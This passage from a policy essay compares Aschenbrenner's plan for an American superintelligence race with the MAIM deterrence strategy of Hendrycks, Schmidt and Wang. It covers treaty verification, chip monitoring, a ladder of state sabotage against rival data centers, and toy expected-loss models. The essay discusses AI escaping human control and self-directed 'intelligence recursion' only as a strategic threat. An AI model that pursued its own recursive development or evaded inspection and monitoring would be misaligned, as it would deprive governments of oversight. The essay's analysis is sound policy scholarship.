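Holding back is better once *p* exceeds two-thirds. A causal reasoner would object that *p* is only a correlation and that America's choice does not change China's. Even someone who accepts Mowshowitz's theory needs a reason to think that leaders in Washington and Beijing reason so similarly. Inspections could reduce some of this uncertainty, because each side could then respond to what the other does.

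### Whether a deal could hold

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful", mainly because he thinks the temptation to cheat would be too great. He argues that disarmament has tended to fail when technology was changing fast, citing the arms limits after the First World War and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. He also points to the poor record of climate treaties, which he thinks should have been much easier.

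Mowshowitz put the chance that no good deal exists at about 60%, then raised it to 80% to allow for governments failing to recognize a good deal. He also thought it at least 50% likely that a deal could, in theory, be made to hold once the incentives became clear. If that last figure applies to deals that governments reach, the chance of a lasting one is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If he had already counted stability as part of a good deal, it is nearer 20%. He gave these numbers loosely, and even a lasting deal would only give alignment research more time. His estimates make both a treaty and Aschenbrenner's plan long shots.

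The dispute depends heavily on whether a country could cheat in secret. Aschenbrenner's own forecast weakens his case here, since he expects the largest clusters to draw 100 gigawatts, and nobody can hide a power supply of that size. Mowshowitz and Futerman both think the size of such projects would help each side monitor the other. But a country that already had huge commercial data centers could use them for a secret training run without building anything new, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

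*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to solve this problem. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would take effect in stages. Governments would locate existing AI chips and monitor them. The proposal assumes that the parties do not trust each other. Chinese labs have matched American models for less money, which makes the agreement harder to enforce, because inspectors have to watch more data centers when a dangerous model needs less computing.

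Futerman thinks the timing favors a deal. The Baruch Plan failed partly because one side already had the weapon, whereas nobody has superintelligence yet and neither side can be sure of winning the race. He also argues that states share an interest in preserving nuclear deterrence, since a country about to lose its deterrent might attack first. On this view, governments could agree to stop even if they never feared the technology itself.

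David Manheim, who studies AI policy, found Aschenbrenner's politics inconsistent because, in the essay, a government is perceptive enough to take over the labs but never notices that it might lose control of what they build. Aschenbrenner's answer is that the same realization would make both governments see what they stood to lose by coming second. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger depends on how likely leaders think they are to lose control. Many would race if they put that risk at 5%, but few would at 50% unless they expected the other side to go ahead regardless.

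Diplomacy has not gone far. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson still saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries. His Hoover Institution paper describes both the companies' race and the superpowers' race as barely controlled.

### From the essay to Washington

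The framing spread quickly. When Ivanka Trump shared the essay with her followers, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, responded that cooperating with China would better serve American interests. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build AGI. The commission stressed public-private partnerships but proposed no specific investments. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such an effort, notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner brought it into the mainstream.

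The commission's report started an argument on the EA Forum about whether the community was partly to blame. One member, who wrote that they had spent the day crying, thought the community had contributed through work that began before Aschenbrenner's. Another said that the community's ideas and mentors had shaped Aschenbrenner, and that he probably would not have written the essay without them. Others replied that nobody had made him write the chapter on China, and that most members opposed an arms race. Someone asked "Should I lie to people?" in response to a harsher critic, who had said that people who spend years announcing that superintelligence is near and immensely powerful should expect someone to try to build it first.

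Some participants thought the community had done more harm by supporting export controls, which one called a declaration of hostility. The controls complicate the charge against Aschenbrenner because they show that Washington was treating AI as a contest with China before he wrote. He may have sped up that shift, but there is no good way to measure by how much.

By 2025 President Trump was using the same language. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes him declaring that "America is going to win it". But securitization theory also requires the audience to accept measures outside normal politics, and Aschenbrenner's forecasts have been less accurate there. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), Dubach found the essay more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He counted eight technology and infrastructure forecasts that had come true by May 2026 and eight others that had failed.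 The failures included a voluntary merger of the labs, trillions of dollars from Congress, a coalition of democracies and tighter export controls.

Some of those verdicts came early. Aschenbrenner forecast The Project by 2028, and the two-year scorecard still lists it as "open". The New Atlantis describes Stargate, a data-center venture with planned investment of about $100 billion a year, as a step toward it. As a share of the economy, that is roughly what the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost at their peak. But Stargate is commercial and does not put the government in charge of the research.

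China has not behaved as Aschenbrenner expected either. For *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had the AI model Claude check the essay's claims, and readers complained that the first version neglected China. One saw no sign of an arms race. Another thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive but found little evidence of a national push toward AGI. This reader said that spending was small by American standards and that Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help Huawei, which would be strange if it were in a hurry. Claude's reply, which Harris posted, listed counterevidence, including chip smuggling, a conviction for stealing Google's chip secrets, and the American and Chinese governments' refusal to join a February 2026 declaration on military AI. So far this counts against both Aschenbrenner's forecast of an all-out Chinese effort and Hanania's fear that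 American rhetoric would quickly produce one.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies securitization theory to AI, suggests why this could change. As systems come closer to giving a decisive military advantage, the security framing becomes easier to believe, regardless of what anyone writes. If so, Futerman and Aschenbrenner could both be partly right, since an essay can spread a framing that later lasts because the technology supports it.

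In December 2026 the American government was more involved in AI than in 2024 but ran no national lab. Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as part of a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September. The newsletter Transformer described three major bills, none of which had passed, that would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models.

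The government came closest to compelling a lab in a dispute with Anthropic over military use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026. Aschenbrenner had predicted that the labs would join the national effort more or less voluntarily. The case looks more like what Futerman feared, with national security officials penalizing a developer for the limits it wanted to set.

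## Superintelligence Strategy and the alternative of deterrence

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to let a country defeat even a nuclear-armed rival, and a rival that believed this would have good reason to attack first. Futerman, who thinks nuclear deterrence has helped prevent war between the great powers since the Second World War, warned in 2024 that such an attack could be conventional or even nuclear. The United States could avoid it only by disabling China's deterrent before China noticed the attempt, and data centers as large as the ones Aschenbrenner describes would make that hard.

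Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer racing or spying to war with a nuclear power. But fear alone could provoke an attack, even if AI never becomes able to defeat a nuclear arsenal. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, consider it an open question whether AI will let states defeat one. One reader of Futerman's post doubted Aschenbrenner's swarms of tiny drones because their batteries would be too small. Oscar Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that an attempt to disable a country's missiles would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation.

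Futerman thought an implicit threat of force might hold an agreement together if each side could watch the other closely enough to catch a secret project. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a strategy based on a similar threat. He wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any rival project that threatens to dominate them, and that governments should turn this impulse into stable deterrence. The paper calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

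*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, since threats of sabotage won't deter them. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post about the paper, Hendrycks compares advanced AI chips to the material for nuclear weapons. Governments would record who owns the chips, inspect data centers and watch them around the clock with tamper-evident cameras. Competitiveness includes making chips at home in case a crisis cuts off the supply from Taiwan.

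Aschenbrenner would agree with much of this. A LessWrong moderator who promoted Hendrycks's post complained that the two works are also alike in presenting what their authors want as inevitable. The complaint is fair, since Hendrycks and his co-authors claim both that MAIM already exists and that governments should work to maintain it.

### From espionage to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons why a state would want to stop a rival's project. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. Or it might keep control and use the AI to dominate other states, so even a government that doesn't worry about alignment could feel threatened.

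The state first has to find out what its rival is doing, mainly through espionage. It then has to judge whether the project is a bid for dominance. The clearest sign is what the authors call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers. AI that merely helps human researchers would not count. If the state decides to act, it can choose from increasingly drastic measures:

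- hackers or blackmailed insiders secretly spoil a training run;
- the state openly attacks the data center's computers or a nearby power plant through their networks;
- it bombs the data center;
- it threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a well-funded effort could delay an AI project by months without a wider war. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states already have this power. Data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Most labs have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

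To make the arrangement more stable, governments would tell each other in advance what would provoke each response. They would build data centers far from cities, so a strike would kill fewer people, and let rivals check what happens inside. An AI inspector could read a lab's code and report only whether the lab was complying, which would protect its other secrets.

Under MAIM, a country threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas under mutual assured destruction it threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

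### The strategies they reject

The paper considers three other strategies. A hands-off strategy would place no restrictions on AI developers, which the paper argues no government concerned with national security could accept. A moratorium would halt development, either immediately or once AI shows dangerous abilities such as hacking. The paper calls this "aspirational, but not a viable plan", because states could cheat and have no reliable way to catch each other.

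One LessWrong writer thought "Superintelligence Strategy" dismissed a moratorium too quickly, and found it strange to reject a negotiated halt as unrealistic while accepting sabotage and bombing as the normal state of affairs. The paper itself cites Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. AI researchers often put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or more, so by Compton's standard the work should stop.

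Hendrycks and Khoja later presented MAIM as a step toward such agreements. They argue that rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless each can detect and stop violations, and that the threat of sabotage gives both sides a reason to allow inspections. Their argument makes a moratorium look more practical than the original paper did. It also means that MAIM in its stable form needs much the same monitoring as a treaty.

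The remaining option is a monopoly, in which one state tries to build superintelligence first and keep it from everyone else. This is close to Aschenbrenner's plan, although he wants to share the benefits afterward. Hendrycks thinks rivals would sabotage an American Manhattan Project for AI, since its data centers would be easy to find and hit. He also argues that staff would be hard to vet and that tight security would slow the work. Mowshowitz agrees that racing is unwise but thinks the paper overstated the certainty that it would lead to war. States rarely launch preventive strikes, even against much clearer threats than superintelligence.

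*America's Superintelligence Project* takes a national project more seriously, but the obstacles it describes support part of Hendrycks's case. Taiwan makes and packages most AI chips, and other parts of the supply chain run through China. A project built with existing components could have Chinese back doors in its data centers from the start. Moving production to the United States would take years, which the country may not have. Delaney adds that China might only need to claim to have planted a back door, since American commanders would then hesitate to trust their AI with military decisions.

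### Lockdown and visibility

"Situational Awareness" and "Superintelligence Strategy" both hold that superintelligence could decide who dominates the world. Their advice differs mainly because Aschenbrenner wants America to win the race safely, while "Superintelligence Strategy" aims to make winning it alone impossible.

| | Aschenbrenner | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to keep out | China above all | Terrorists, rogue states and disloyal insiders |
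| Secrecy | Sealed research sites and constant monitoring of staff | Good security, but with rivals able to see what matters |
| A rival's ability to sabotage | A danger to remove | A restraint to preserve |
| Expectation of China | It will steal and race, and will make a deal once it is losing | It will sabotage a project it fears, and may accept limits that bind both sides |
| Time for safety work | A lead of a year or two | Slower progress on both sides |

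Hendrycks does not completely disagree with Aschenbrenner on China. He supports stronger enforcement of export controls and thinks keeping chips from powerful states is worth considering, but "Superintelligence Strategy" concentrates on rogue states and terrorists.

The conflict over secrecy is harder to resolve. MAIM works only if rivals can see a project and sabotage it, and a perfect lockdown would prevent both. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore stops short of recommending one. On the scale of security levels that Aschenbrenner also uses, Hendrycks recommends level 3 or 4, which would stop most criminals and insiders. He considers level 5, meant to keep out the most capable states, extremely difficult and much less important. Delaney advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race not to pursue level 5.

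This leaves American model weights open to Chinese theft, because a spy with enough access to sabotage a training run can often copy the model too. Under MAIM, the theft that Aschenbrenner fears most could prevent a war, since a country that can copy each advance may never fall far enough behind to want one. But China has fewer advanced chips and might fall behind even with the same model. Every copy also gives terrorists another place to steal from, which works against the paper's goal of nonproliferation.

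It also seems hard to build security that stops everyone except a superpower, since a lab could hardly leave a known weakness unfixed so that China could keep spying. As security improves, inspections would have to replace spying. Hendrycks and Khoja expect something like this in the long run, but the change depends on governments agreeing to inspections before the labs become too hard to spy on.

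### When sabotage looks worthwhile

A simple example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on what a rival can see. Country A runs a large AI project, and country B thinks there is a chance *p* that it will give A complete dominance, which would cost B 100 points. Sabotage works 80% of the time. It also costs B 20 points in retaliation and risk of war, even if the project was harmless. B's expected loss is:

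- 100*p* if it does nothing;
- 20 + 20*p* if it attacks.

Attacking is better for B once *p* exceeds 25%. At 20%, B expects to lose 20 points by doing nothing and 24 by attacking, so it leaves the project alone. At 40%, the expected losses are 40 and 28, so it attacks, even though the project is probably harmless.

Suppose inspectors can tell B for certain whether the project is dangerous while there is still time to stop it. B can then wait and attack only if it has to. With a 40% chance of danger, it expects to lose 0.4 × 40 = 16 points by waiting, compared with 28 by attacking immediately. But if B learns that A is about to move the project into a sealed underground site, it can no longer wait for the inspectors' answer. It expects to lose 28 points if it attacks now and 40 if it doesn't, so it attacks before the move.

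Once the site is finished, A is much safer. If sabotage works only 10% of the time, B's expected cost from attacking is 20 + 90*p*, which is always worse than doing nothing. The prospect of heavy retaliation could also deter B. Dubach notes that Aschenbrenner wants nuclear deterrence against strikes on American data centers. If retaliation cost B 80 points instead of 20, an attack would not be worthwhile even if the threat from A were certain.

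The defenses Aschenbrenner proposes could protect an American project if they were completed, but the years spent building them would be dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival that hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate would give other states "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a government might build the same defenses mainly to keep out North Korea or terrorists, and China would have to guess the government's motive.

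### Whether the threat would deter anyone

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz called the proposal "highly not crazy" if its assumptions held, but doubted that they did. He argued that each government would have to be confident that at least one rival takes superintelligence seriously, that this rival would try to stop the government from building it, and that the attempt would either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea, he noted, built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. He added that superintelligence has no equivalent of a nuclear test to show that a country has crossed the line, and that leaders might prefer to believe that nothing much is happening.

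He was also unsure what a few months of sabotage would achieve. AI could take over more of the work from people a spy might recruit, and companies could defend their networks better. A LessWrong commenter thought cyberattacks would rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks, and pointed out that several companies run dozens of large data center sites. Another expected any country serious about winning to put its computers deep underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting against sabotage takes time and money away from research, though a government that expected to gain control of the world might accept those losses and cheat anyway.

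Another LessWrong writer argued that MAIM has no stable equilibrium. Nuclear retaliation is almost certain to destroy the country that attacks first, whereas sabotage may only delay a project. The writer assumed that superintelligence could be infinitely valuable, which makes racing always better than restraint. But under that assumption, no threat short of certain failure could deter anyone, because any chance of success would justify any finite loss. If the value is finite, whether racing is better depends on how likely sabotage is to work and how much it harms the victim.

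In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published about a week after the paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the second of these is the weak point. A country loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so the threat of sabotage adds little to what it risks by racing. In the example above, suppose dominance is worth 100 points to A, A loses 10 points if its project is wrecked, and B is sure to attack. Racing is still worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12 points, against zero for stopping. To deter A, the attack would have to inflict a loss of more than 25 points, which probably means threatening much more than the project.

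Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it fails to stop a determined state. They argue that threatening the riskiest methods might steer a rival toward safer ones, and that minor sabotage would warn the rival before a major attack. They also say MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked. That is true if the aim is only to break the project, but sabotage can't serve as a warning unless the victim recognizes it as sabotage. A lab that blames a software bug for its failed training run will just try again.

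Rehman and colleagues also worried that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early, and called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider the threat self-defense against a bid for total power. They think the race itself creates the risk of a mistaken attack, whatever the resulting policy is called. They have a point, since B in the example would be tempted to attack even if nobody had written about MAIM. But a government may also make an attack easier to order by preparing cyberattacks and telling its officials to expect sabotage. Futerman's charge against Aschenbrenner, that predicting a conflict can help cause it, applies here too.

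The critics also disputed where Superintelligence Strategy draws the line for intervention. David Abecassis argued that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would take months or years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs if it were faster. They add that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a power outage is easy to see, while AI research may become automated gradually, without an obvious moment to intervene.

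Delaney, who had earlier criticized MAIM with Peter Wildeford, divided the argument into three claims and estimated how likely each was if the ones before it held:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence (70%).
- China will then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60%).
- America will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

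Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will restrain America. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China carries out serious sabotage and America does not back down, so MAIM would lead to a dangerous confrontation about two-thirds as often as it worked.

Delaney considers separately whether MAIM is desirable. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone more worried about nuclear winter, or about sharing the future with the Chinese government, might not. Either way, he recommends research on alignment and on ways to verify an agreement.

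Two of the RAND critics later worked on alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI ecosystem, drawing on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Resilience would give a country less reason to panic if its rival pulled ahead, but only if the country could survive coming second, which Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks both doubt.
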